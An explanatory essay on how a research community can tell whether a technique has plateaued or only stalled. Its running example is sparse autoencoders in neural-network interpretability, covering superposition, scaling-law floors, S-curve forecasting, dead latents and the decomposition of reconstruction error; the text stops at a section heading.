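# How a research community can tell whether a technique has plateaued or only stalled

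## What a plateau is and why it is hard to recognise

A technique in science or engineering often improves quickly for some years and then stops improving. Whether researchers should keep working on it depends on why progress stopped. A technique has plateaued when more effort and resources, within the same family of methods, would bring little further progress towards the goal. It has only stalled when progress would resume once somebody supplied a missing input, such as data, computing power, a tool or a new idea within the same family.

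A plateau and a stall look the same from the outside. A chart of past results shows what people achieved with the effort they made, whereas calling a technique "plateaued" predicts what they would achieve with more. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, have faced this problem with one of their most popular tools, the sparse autoencoder, since 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its research on the tool in March of that year. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision and added that it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues".

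### Four causes of one flat curve

A curve can be flat because it has reached one of three ceilings, or only because the technique lacks something it needs. A technique ceiling is the best result that a given family of methods can reach, whatever the resources. A task ceiling is the best result that any method could reach. A measurement ceiling is the score above which a test can no longer measure improvement, because of noise, errors or too few items.

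Suppose some engineers build a program that identifies birds from sound recordings and test it every year on the same 1,000 recordings. It identifies 700 correctly in the first year, then 820, 880, 900 and 900 in the next four. Each of the following situations would produce these numbers.

| Cause | What is going on | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Technique ceiling | The program judges each second of sound separately. In 100 recordings a rare species sings the same notes as a common one in a different order, and every program of this design answers with the common one. | A different design |
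| Task ceiling | In 100 recordings the wind drowns out the bird. No program and no person could name it. | Nothing |
| Measurement ceiling | The program names every bird correctly, but whoever prepared the test wrote down the wrong species for 100 recordings. | A corrected test with harder recordings in it |
| Missing resources | In 100 recordings the bird belongs to a species that the engineers had no examples of when they trained the program. | Recordings of those species |

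Only the shortage of recordings is a stall. With a technique ceiling or a task ceiling, the program has plateaued, and the sensible response is to redesign it in the first case and to stop in the second. With a measurement ceiling, the score cannot show whether the program has plateaued, because it may still be improving on birds that the test does not contain. Real cases often have several causes. The program would also score 900 if its errors came from forty mislabelled recordings, thirty windy ones and thirty of unfamiliar species. Each remedy would then bring only a small gain, and none would look like the answer.

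Even with all these facts, "the program has plateaued" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies the family of methods, the goal and the resources. For example, the program that judges each second separately has plateaued if the family is "programs that judge each second separately". If the family is "programs that learn from labelled recordings", it has only stalled for lack of an idea, because that family would also include a version that tracks the order of notes.

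The goal matters in the same way. Engineers who want to estimate how many birds live in a forest may care little about the last 100 recordings, and they may get a better estimate by putting up more microphones even if the test score doesn't change. Resources matter too, because recordings of the missing species might take a week to collect or ten years of expeditions. A shortage that nobody can afford to end has much the same practical effect as a ceiling, so a claim about a plateau needs to specify a budget. People who agree on every fact about a technique can still disagree about whether it has plateaued if they have different goals or budgets in mind.

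### Leaving too early and staying too long

Researchers who misjudge a flat curve may abandon a method too early or stay with it too long. If they abandon it too early, they miss the results that would have come, and they may never find out, because nobody is producing the evidence that would expose the mistake. The skills and software also decay. If they stay too long, they keep producing evidence, but they lose years of work and leave alternatives untried.

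Interpretability research offers a possible example of each error. Smith and colleagues speculated in 2025 that their community had over-invested in sparse autoencoders. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* judged that the team's progress in 2024 had been much slower than it could have been. The team had spent that year improving a technical score without knowing what a better score would let anyone do. It nevertheless wrote that it could not rule out achieving more ambitious goals with time and investment.

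Researchers may have abandoned an older technique too early. Before sparse autoencoders, they tried to read networks one neuron at a time, and most of them gave up. In the autumn of 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire who had helped produce some of the original evidence against neurons, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread that evidence. If he is right, part of the effort that went into sparse autoencoders was needed only because researchers gave up on neurons too soon. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and judging it requires knowing what was supposed to be wrong with neurons.

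### Neurons and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, the activation, for each piece of text or image. The main list has 512 numbers even in Pythia-70M, a very small language model studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). Researchers can record all of these numbers for any input, but they have no key to what the numbers mean.

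The obvious starting point is the single neuron, which is one position in the list at a layer where the network applies a simple function to each position separately. Because the positions are treated separately, there is some reason to expect one concept to line up with one position. There is little reason to expect a position to mean anything by itself in other places, such as the running total that a language model passes from layer to layer, because no position there is special.

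Even real neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In an older example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Most neurons in the small language model were polysemantic. Cammarata recounts that the median neuron scored 0 on an interpretability scale that ran up to 14.

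The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting concepts share neurons. Each concept gets a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, and the directions overlap slightly. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles can grow exponentially with *n*. Because the directions overlap, an active concept makes some others look slightly active too. This interference stays low if each concept appears only rarely, because overlapping concepts then seldom occur together.

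Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this can happen. They trained tiny networks to store five artificial concepts of unequal importance in two numbers. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The team wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

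A polysemantic neuron is also weaker evidence for superposition than it seems. Bricken and colleagues worked out a case with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common concepts that never occur together and are each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for one concept, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two concepts, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the neuron that fires for two unrelated concepts because the loss is lower, even though the network has no superposition. Cammarata gives another explanation, that a neuron's seemingly unrelated functions mostly develop from one original function during training.

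### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition does hold, the natural next step is to recover the hidden directions from a large collection of activations. Mathematicians know this problem as sparse dictionary learning, and it has an ancestor in the sparse coding models of neuroscience. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that solves it approximately. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a list *z* of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used at OpenAI, the two steps are

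*z* = TopK(*E*(*x* − *b*)),  *x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

Here *E* and *D* are learned matrices, *b* is a learned offset and *x̂* is the rebuilt activation. Each entry of *z* belongs to one latent, and the matching column of *D* is that latent's direction, so *D* is the dictionary. TopK keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts *E*, *D* and *b* to minimise the squared distance between *x* and *x̂* over millions or billions of activations. Nobody specifies in advance which concepts the latents should stand for. The SAEs of 2023 had no TopK step and instead kept every positive entry, with a penalty for large totals that pushed most entries to zero.

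*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates superposition with three colours stored in two dimensions. Let red be the direction (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. Suppose an SAE with three latents has learned exactly these directions in both its encoder and decoder, with *b* = 0 and *k* = 1. An activation of pure green at strength 2 is (−1, 1.73). The encoder measures how far this activation points along each direction and gets −1 for red, 2 for green and −1 for blue. TopK keeps only the green entry, and the decoder returns twice the green direction, which is the original activation.

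Now suppose red at strength 2 and green at strength 1 occur together. The activation is (1.5, 0.87), and the encoder's readings are 1.5 for red, 0 for green and −1.5 for blue. The SAE keeps only red and reconstructs the activation as (1.5, 0), losing green and a quarter of the activation's squared length. Raising *k* to 2 changes nothing, because interference from red exactly cancels the green reading. The dictionary is perfect, and a slower method that tried pairs of directions would correctly recover red at strength 2 and green at strength 1. But someone who saw only the output might conclude that the SAE had never learned green.

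Real SAEs pose the same kind of puzzle on a larger scale. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible causes for a researcher's failure to find a concept in an SAE: the representation chosen for study, the constraints on the dictionary, the training data or the encoding procedure. More data would fix a problem with the training data but not all of the others.

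Three numbers describe an SAE. Its width, *n*, is the number of latents in the dictionary. The toy SAE has a width of 3. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues went up to 16 million on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The second number is sparsity, *k*, the number of latents active at one time (many papers write L0). The third is the reconstruction error, the share of the activations' variance that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues compute it by dividing the average squared distance between *x* and *x̂* by the average squared distance between *x* and the average activation. The error is 0 for perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation.

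Low reconstruction error doesn't make an SAE useful. Reconstruction becomes trivial as *k* approaches the length of the activation. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reach zero error with a single active latent by holding an entry for every possible activation, and it would explain nothing. People want a dictionary whose entries mean something and help with some further job, which is much harder to measure. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues reported that they had spent quite some time looking for one easily measured quantity that would show whether an SAE was working, and had found nothing satisfactory. So people have argued about whether SAEs have plateaued without ever agreeing on how to measure their progress.

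### From the first papers to the split of 2026

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published an interim report on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2022. The method became popular through two papers on small models, published by Cunningham and colleagues in September 2023 and by Bricken's team at Anthropic that October. In May 2024 Anthropic published a study of SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and OpenAI published its work on GPT-4 in June. The interpretability researcher who blogs as agarriga wrote in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that enthusiasm peaked that year.

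Researchers grew more doubtful about SAEs in 2025. In January, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) described several weaknesses of SAEs, and in March Google DeepMind's team announced that it was pulling back from them. But agarriga considered the general turn against the method an overcorrection.

By 2026 people were disagreeing about different things. In February, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) asked whether SAEs do any better than random baselines. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, ICML 2026) defended the method by separating two goals, arguing that SAEs may be poor tools for acting on concepts researchers already have in mind and still be very good at finding concepts nobody had thought of. In May, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM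 Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced a tool that translates an activation into ordinary English and then rebuilds the activation from the text. This kept the autoencoder but dropped the dictionary, and whether it counts as progress within the family or a replacement for it depends on how one defines the family.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) returned to neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay. Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried single neurons on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. On 3 December, Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done as much as anyone to start the enthusiasm for SAEs, described a change of course. Its long-term aim had been to understand models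 fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that over the past year the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His first reason was that present-day safety work needs interpretability now, which would be a reason to change course whether or not SAEs had plateaued.

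## Estimating a ceiling from a scaling curve

Some techniques improve so regularly with size that researchers can extrapolate. They build the same kind of system at several sizes, plot its error against its size and fit a formula to the points. The fitted curve estimates the error at sizes nobody has built. If the formula allows for some error that no increase in size removes, the fit also estimates the technique's ceiling. Researchers could use this method to find out whether SAEs have plateaued without training larger ones, and in 2024 OpenAI's team published the numbers needed to try it.

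### Power laws with and without a floor

The usual formula is a power law, error = *A* / *n*^*b*, where *n* is the size and *A* and *b* are constants. Every doubling of *n* cuts the error by the same percentage, and the error approaches zero as *n* grows. A technique that follows such a law has no ceiling, although each equal gain requires a larger increase in *n* than the last.

Adding a floor *E* gives error = *E* + *A* / *n*^*b*. Doubling *n* now cuts only the part of the error above *E*, so the error never falls below *E*. On a log-log chart, a pure power law is a straight line, while a power law with a floor gradually flattens.

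Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on activations from a layer near the end of GPT-4. They trained each one until its error had practically stopped falling, and then fitted a single law to width *n* and sparsity *k* together:

*L*(*n*, *k*) = exp(α + βₖ ln *k* + βₙ ln *n* + γ ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(ζ + η ln *k*)

Here *L* is the reconstruction error, and the fitted values are α = −0.50, βₖ = 0.26, βₙ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider, which leaves the second term as the floor because it does not contain *n*.

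The law becomes simpler at a fixed sparsity. For *k* = 32, ln *k* is about 3.47. The constant part of the first exponent is then −0.50 + 0.26 × 3.47 = 0.40, and the coefficient of ln *n* is −0.017 − 0.042 × 3.47 = −0.163. The floor is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 3.47), or about 0.20. The whole law reduces to

*L*(*n*, 32) ≈ 0.20 + 1.49 / *n*^0.163

| Latents | Error above the floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|
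| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Taken at face value, the law means that an SAE with 32 active latents can never reconstruct more than about 80% of the variance at this layer. It also means that SAEs approach this ceiling very slowly as they get wider. Each doubling of the width removes about 11% of the error above the floor, so halving that error takes about 70 times as many latents. An SAE would need about 24 trillion latents to come within 0.01 of the floor, far more than a team with a realistic budget could afford to train.

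Allowing more active latents lowers the floor only a little, to 0.18 at *k* = 128, and the law holds only while *k* is small. Errors of this size make a model noticeably worse at predicting text. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

### What the floor might be

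Gao and colleagues kept a floor in their formula because it fitted the data much better with one than without, although they had expected the error to keep falling towards zero. A language model's error has a floor because text is partly unpredictable, but an SAE receives the very activation it has to reconstruct, so an arbitrarily large one could reconstruct every activation perfectly.

They do not fully understand the floor, but they suspect that activations are a mixture of components with different amounts of structure. An SAE works by exploiting directions that recur. Random noise has none, so an SAE can reduce its error on noise only by covering the whole space more densely. To measure how slowly the error falls, the team trained SAEs on lists of 768 random numbers. The exponent was only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for activations of a similar length from GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI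 model. Halving the error takes 14 times as many latents at an exponent of 0.26 and about 33 million times as many at 0.04. Such a curve looks flat over any range of widths that somebody could train, and fitting a scaling curve to it would produce a floor.

Under this explanation, the error floor is a practical limit on the technique, though not a strict one, and the part of the activations left unexplained at that floor contains little worth finding. If the remaining error instead came from meaningful structure that a sum of a few fixed directions cannot capture, researchers would have good reason to look for another design. A fitted floor of 0.20 is compatible with both explanations.

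### Why a floor is hard to identify

It is also hard to tell from such data whether there is a floor. Suppose a team had measured only SAEs with 131,072 and 1 million latents and found exactly the errors that the law gives. The table shows four curves that pass through both points, each with a different floor. The third curve is the law itself.

| Floor | Error at 370,000 latents | Error at 16 million | Error at 1 billion |
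|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.286 | 0.208 |
| 0.10 | 0.386 | 0.291 | 0.224 |
| 0.20 | 0.385 | 0.299 | 0.250 |
| 0.30 | 0.381 | 0.320 | 0.305 |

Between the two measured widths, the curve with no floor and the curve with a floor of 0.20 differ by less than 0.5%. Ordinary noise would hide that difference, and Gao and colleagues describe their individual fits as noisy, especially for GPT-4. At 16 million latents, the width of the largest SAE they trained, the curves are still only about 0.01 apart. They separate clearly only near a billion latents, about 60 times that width.

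The real fit used more than two SAEs, so it constrains the floor better than this example does, but the team published no margin of error for it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends checking a fitted curve against larger runs that the fit did not use, and repeating runs with different random seeds. The SAE with 16 million latents would have been the obvious check here, but Gao and colleagues lacked the computing power to train it to convergence, so they could not include it in the series. Even with a fully trained SAE, they would have had to detect a difference of about 0.01.

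Leaving out the floor also changes the slope. In the example, it roughly halves the exponent, from 0.163 to 0.078. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports nearly the same reduction for six language models in the Pythia series. For those models, however, the formula with a floor fitted the data far better, with a mean squared error almost ten times smaller.

The standard program for fitting scaling laws to language models starts from a grid of guesses, improves each guess until no small change helps, and returns the single best result. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked instead for all the curves that fit about equally well. On artificial data, they found two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the best possible. When extrapolated to 300 times the training range, the two curves gave estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss that differed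 by a factor of 75.

On four published datasets, curves that fitted at least as well as the standard program's fit differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this spread came from poor optimisation, because the program's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. A better program would narrow the range, but the artificial example shows that it can stay wide even when the program's fit is almost optimal.

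The floor is often the least certain part of the fit. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared scaling laws fitted to independent samples, each of 128 training runs on models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed well near the data, but their floors varied widely, and the study concludes that such estimates are unreliable until the curve begins to saturate. They are therefore of little use for predicting a plateau before the curve starts to flatten. Floors are also hard to estimate for SAEs. Zaher and colleagues fitted curves layer by layer and could identify a floor at only 6 of 68 layers.

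One remedy is to fit the shape of the curve before estimating its floor. If two runs share the same floor, subtracting one error from the other cancels the floor. *Skaling* (2026) does this with pairs of runs. For a standard scaling law, the average error of distant forecasts fell from 2.46% to 0.79% on one dataset and from 5.17% to 3.67% on another. The method still adds no information about widths that nobody has tried.

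### The ceiling of an S-curve

Forecasters faced the same problem much earlier with growth over time. Sales of a new product or cases in an epidemic often rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again until they reach a ceiling. The most common formula for such an S-curve is the logistic function, *S*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + exp(−*a*(*t* − *t*₀))), where *M* is the ceiling, *a* the steepness and *t*₀ the midpoint, when growth is fastest.

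Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured how well partial data determine *M*. They generated artificial data from known curves, added random noise and fitted about 35,000 S-curves to the results. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. (In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) the confidence for a similar case is 95%.)

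Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, applied the tables from that study to three real series, which ended in 2017 or 2018:

| Series | Share of the curve covered | Uncertainty of the ceiling | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US oil from fracking | 30% | ±30% | 95% |
| World energy consumption | 70% | ±14% | 90% |
| US oil from traditional wells | 85% | ±2.8% | 95% |

These margins look modest, but they depend on two things a forecaster seldom knows: where the ceiling is and whether growth follows a logistic curve. Saying that the data cover 30% of a curve requires an estimate of the ceiling, and if that estimate is far too low, so is the stated uncertainty.

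*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why early data contain so little information about the ceiling. In logistic growth, a quantity *y* grows at the rate *ry*(1 − *y*/*M*), where *r* is a constant and *M* is the ceiling. While *y* is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 whatever the ceiling is. At *y* = 1, it is 0.99 for a ceiling of 100 and 0.999 for a ceiling of 1,000, and a little noise can hide the difference.

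Other S-curves make the ceiling even harder to estimate. If growth is exponential until *y* reaches half the ceiling and then slows, early data contain no information about the ceiling, even if they are unlimited and free of noise. Fitting a logistic curve to such data will still produce a value for *M*, but that value comes from the choice of formula.

Estimated ceilings also tend to be too low. Modis, who by 2007 had fitted S-curves two or three times a day for 22 years, warned that every fitting program has this bias. He compensated by making several fits with different weights and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later, though within his margin of error.

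Other forecasts missed by far more. *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) recounts that the biologist Raymond Pearl fitted a logistic curve to the US censuses from 1790 to 1910 and concluded that the population would never exceed 197 million. The 2020 census counted 331 million. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. They found that early estimates of a ceiling tend to drift towards twice the current level, and they suggest treating an estimate made before the midpoint as a lower bound. Researchers who judge a technique by a fitted S-curve are therefore more likely to abandon it too early than to stay too long.

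### When a new design moves the curve

A forecast can also go wrong when a new method arrives. In 2008, an analyst could have estimated the ceiling of traditional drilling quite accurately and still have been badly wrong about the future of American oil. Until about then, production closely followed Modis's logistic curve, which was about 80% complete. Then fracking spread, and production rose far above the curve. By the end of 2015, fracking produced more oil than traditional wells did. Modis gave each method its own curve, and the one for traditional wells still fits very well.

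Something similar happened with SAEs. In the ReLU SAEs of 2023, the penalty that made the list sparse also shrank the entries that the SAE needed, whereas TopK SAEs need no such penalty. Gao and colleagues compared the two designs with 128 active latents and found that TopK had lower error and a steeper curve, so its advantage grew with width. A forecast extrapolated from ReLU SAEs would have been too pessimistic about SAEs in general, and increasingly so at larger widths.

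To measure how much of the improvement came from avoiding shrinkage, the team kept each SAE's dictionary and its choice of active latents fixed and recalculated only how strongly those latents were active. The strengths went up on average in the ReLU SAEs but not in the TopK ones. This correction closed only part of the gap, so TopK must have other advantages. The floor of 0.20 is likewise specific to TopK SAEs trained with one recipe, and Gao and colleagues expected that others could improve on it. They thought, for example, that using exactly *k* latents for every piece of text was probably wasteful.

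Training faults can also flatten a curve. As SAEs get wider, a growing share of their latents may stop activating during training and never recover. Researchers usually call a latent dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens (short pieces of text). Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% die. If 90% of a million latents are dead, the SAE is effectively about 100,000 latents wide, and the law at *k* = 32 gives an error of roughly 0.43 instead of 0.36. A researcher who plotted error against nominal width would see the curve level off because of dead latents, not because SAEs had reached a limit.

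Two changes largely fixed the problem. The first was to start training with each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, so that a latent initially detects the same pattern that it adds to the reconstruction. The second was to add a small term to the training objective that trains a few hundred dead latents at each step to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. This second change adds about 10% to the computation. With both changes, only 7% of the latents were dead in the SAE with 16 million. The dead latents had therefore caused a stall, since the changes that largely fixed them stayed within the same family of techniques and needed little extra computation.

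Too little training can have the same effect. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE on GPT-4 needs to converge grows roughly as *n*^0.65, so one with 16 times as many latents needs about six times as much data, and each token takes more compute to process. Teams are therefore most likely to cut training short on their widest SAEs. This raises those SAEs' errors and bends the curve upwards at the end where researchers look for a floor.

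### When error falls without new discoveries

Dead latents and short training make SAEs look closer to their limit than they are. A curve can also mislead in the opposite direction, by continuing to improve while the SAE finds little that is new. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe how this could happen. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few features and that each feature *i* is present in a fraction *pᵢ* of the inputs. They also assume that every latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy directions at right angles to one another. The last two assumptions are false for real networks, but they make the problem tractable, because the total loss is then a simple sum:

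total loss = *p*₁*L*₁(*n*₁) + *p*₂*L*₂(*n*₂) + …

Here *nᵢ* is the number of latents the SAE uses for feature *i*, and *Lᵢ* is the remaining loss on that feature, counting both the reconstruction error and the penalty for active latents. The *nᵢ* must add up to the dictionary's width, *N*, so training an SAE amounts to dividing a fixed number of latents among the features.

In the simplest case, each feature is either present or absent, and a single latent captures it completely. The best SAE has one latent for each of the *N* most common features, so every new latent captures a new feature. If the frequencies *pᵢ* fall off as 1/*i*^(1+α), the reducible loss follows a familiar kind of power law, falling as 1/*N*^α. This α is unrelated to the α in the law of Gao and colleagues.

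But some features may be continuous. A network might store the time of day, for example, as a position on a circle. Michaud and colleagues call such a feature a manifold. They trained small ReLU SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, levelling off only after dozens. With 4 latents, each covered a large arc, and with 24, a small one. All of these latents represent one circle, so the later ones tile a structure that the SAE has already found.

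Latents that tile one feature are unavailable for discovering others. Suppose that the circle occurs in 10% of inputs and an undiscovered feature in 0.01%, and that the loss on a feature with no latents is 1. If one more latent on the circle reduces the loss on the circle by 0.005, the total loss falls by 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005. Using that latent for the rare feature would reduce the total loss by at most 0.0001. An SAE that minimises its loss will therefore use the latent on the circle.

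To see what this does at scale, Michaud and colleagues adapted a calculation by Ari Brill, in which the loss on every feature falls as 1/*nᵢ*^β. In the best allocation, one more latent would bring the same gain on every feature that the SAE has found. This makes *nᵢ* proportional to *pᵢ*^(1/(1+β)), and the outcome depends on which of the two exponents is larger:

| | Total loss falls as | Features found grow as |
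|---|---|---|
| α smaller than β | 1/*N*^α | *N* |
| β smaller than α | 1/*N*^β | *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)) |

The number of features an SAE finds grows in proportion to its width when α is smaller than β, but when β is smaller, most of the new latents go to common manifolds. For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE ten times as wide finds only five times as many features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which the most common feature was a manifold and the others were simple. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Its loss still followed a smooth power law, so a researcher who looked only at the loss would have seen steady progress.

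Whether real SAEs behave like this is uncertain, because nobody has measured either exponent well. To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two SAEs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope by how often they activate. The frequencies fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. By their own definition, though, the slope should equal −(1 + α), which would make α negative and put these SAEs in the harmless case. They also give a more speculative estimate of 0.07 to 0.34, based on the scaling laws of language models.

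The value of β depends on the shape of the manifold. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, below all of their estimates of α. Points on a hollow sphere all have the same strength, but real features are probably stronger in some inputs than in others. When they let the strength vary, the SAEs stopped tiling. The SAEs used about two latents for each dimension, one for each direction along it, and extra latents brought no further gain. Michaud and colleagues consider this the more realistic case and probably the strongest argument against their own concern.

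Michaud and colleagues also looked for direct signs of tiling. Latents that tile one small manifold should have nearly parallel directions, but few latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs do. Some of those SAEs contained between 10 and 100 latents with an almost identical neighbour, and in the one they examined closely, every such neighbour was dead. Near-duplicates were more common in SAEs trained on the image model Inception v1, but these may be plain copies, which the training penalty hardly discourages. The researchers leave the question open.

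## What the unexplained remainder consists of

A scaling curve reduces everything an SAE fails to reconstruct to one number. Researchers can also examine the individual failures. In the bird example, an engineer could listen to the 100 recordings that the program gets wrong and hear whether they contain unfamiliar species or familiar notes in a different order. The same check could work for SAEs. A wider dictionary will reduce the remaining error if it consists of concepts that the dictionary has no room for yet, but will help little if the error consists of something that a sum of a few fixed directions cannot express.

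OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, which announced the GPT-4 SAEs, suggested that width was a large part of the problem. Large language models represent a huge number of concepts, so SAEs may have to be similarly huge to cover nearly all of them. But the floor that Gao and colleagues fitted suggests that some error would remain however wide the SAE was, and they could only guess at the cause. An SAE's error is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each piece of text, so researchers need some way of sorting it before they can interpret it.

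### Splitting the error in two

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the error vector, *x* − *x̂*, by multiplying the activation *x* by a matrix *M*. They used the same matrix for every input and chose it to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

A simple case shows why this might separate missing features from other errors. Suppose activations contain three features at right angles, and an SAE has learned two of them perfectly but lacks the third. The error is then exactly the third component of *x*, and a matrix that keeps this component and deletes the other two predicts the error perfectly.

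Mistakes on features the SAE has already learned tend to look different. Suppose the latent for the first feature activates only when the feature's strength is above 1. The error then equals the strength below 1 and is zero above 1. No matrix can reproduce this pattern, because multiplying by a matrix cannot switch off at a threshold.

Engels and colleagues therefore measured how much of the activation remains unexplained when they add the linear prediction to the SAE's reconstruction:

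nonlinear error = 1 − *R*²(*x*, *x̂* + *Mx*)

*R*² is the share of the variance of *x* that *x̂* + *Mx* explains. The nonlinear error is the remaining share, 1 − *R*², and the linear error is the rest of the SAE's reconstruction error. For example, if an SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and *M* predicts half of that, the linear and nonlinear errors are 15% each.

The team applied this to Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for two Gemma 2 models, and to a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted each matrix on 150,000 of them and tested it on the rest. Depending on the SAE, the matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector. A linear function of *x* predicted the size of the error even better, accounting for 70% to 95% of the variation in its squared length.

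*M* does more than reverse a slight, uniform shrinkage by the SAEs. The Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% too short, but if *M* only corrected for this, the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The measured value was about 0.5.

The most important result is that, at a middle layer of each Gemma model, widening the SAE left the nonlinear error roughly constant at a given sparsity. Wider SAEs had less total error, and the matrix predicted a smaller share of it, so nearly all of the improvement came from the linear part. In the example above, a wider SAE might leave 24% of the variance unexplained, with linear error falling to 9% of the variance and nonlinear error staying at 15%. Engels and colleagues also found that larger and smaller SAEs mostly had trouble reconstructing the same tokens. Allowing more active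 latents did reduce the nonlinear error.

At four other layers, two in each Gemma model, the nonlinear error did fall somewhat as the SAEs got wider, although there were too few SAEs at these layers to be sure. The claim that nonlinear error is constant therefore applies only to some middle layers, and assuming that it stays constant at widths nobody has trained is an extrapolation like those in the previous section.

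Linear error does not always indicate missing features either. When the team fitted a power law with a floor to the total error at layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, the floor lay above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain at any width. They suggest that activations include a dense component, a signal spread over many directions at once. A matrix can copy part of such a signal, but an SAE with few active latents cannot. On this account, the linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense component, and the nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes the SAE makes in reconstructing features it has learned.

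The researchers tested the account on artificial activations built from an SAE's output, so that they knew every feature in advance. They added noise to the activations to imitate a dense component, and noise to the reconstructions to imitate introduced mistakes. Their estimates of the two components correlated with the amounts of noise added at 0.98 and 0.90. The method failed on artificial activations built from random directions, where the apparent nonlinear error changed with the number of missing features even without added noise. The split works only if real features are arranged more like an SAE's dictionary than like random directions, which is plausible but hard to check.

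### Do the two parts differ in kind?

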